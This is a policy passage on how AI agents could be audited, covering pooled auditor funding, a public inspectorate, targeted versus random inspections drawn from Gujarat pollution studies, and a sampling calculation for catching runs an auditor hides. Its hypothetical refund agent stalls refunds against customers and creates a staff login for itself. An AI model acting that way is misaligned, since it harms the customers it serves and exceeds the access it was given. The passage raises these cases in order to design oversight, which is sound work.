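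Pooling fees changes how an auditor is paid but doesn't settle who chooses it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund. The 600 shops using the vendor's refund agent could each contribute, but they should not run the fund because they all save money when the agent stalls. A consumer authority could choose the auditor at random from a list and receive the report first.

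A public inspectorate would not need the company's invitation or depend on its fees. Prosecutors already have some of this power after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An inspectorate could investigate before anyone sues, but it would have to hire from a very small group of specialists. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

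More inspections also achieve little if inspectors visit the wrong plants. In another Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists and the regulator doubled inspections for some plants and assigned the additional visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator's staff chose using their knowledge of local plants. An AI inspectorate would likewise need incident reports and complaints to decide where to go, and could keep some random visits so that no company could rule out an inspection.

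An oversight board checks the auditors, whoever appoints them. California's registry partly does this by letting the state investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. But people can complain about a bad audit only if they notice it, and the customers of a stalling agent would have no way to. The PCAOB's inspectors go further by reading the auditor's files, and the engineers in Gujarat went further still by repeating the measurements.

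Suppose the refund agent's auditor reads 1,000 runs, finds 40 bad ones, reports only 20 of them and passes the rest. A board that re-read 100 of the 980 passed runs, chosen at random, would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 20 hidden bad runs. If the auditor had instead hidden a single serious case, such as a staff login the agent created for itself, the chance would be only about 10%. For cases like that, the board would have to re-read every run in which the agent could have done serious harm, and get the logs directly so that the auditor could not choose which runs the board saw.
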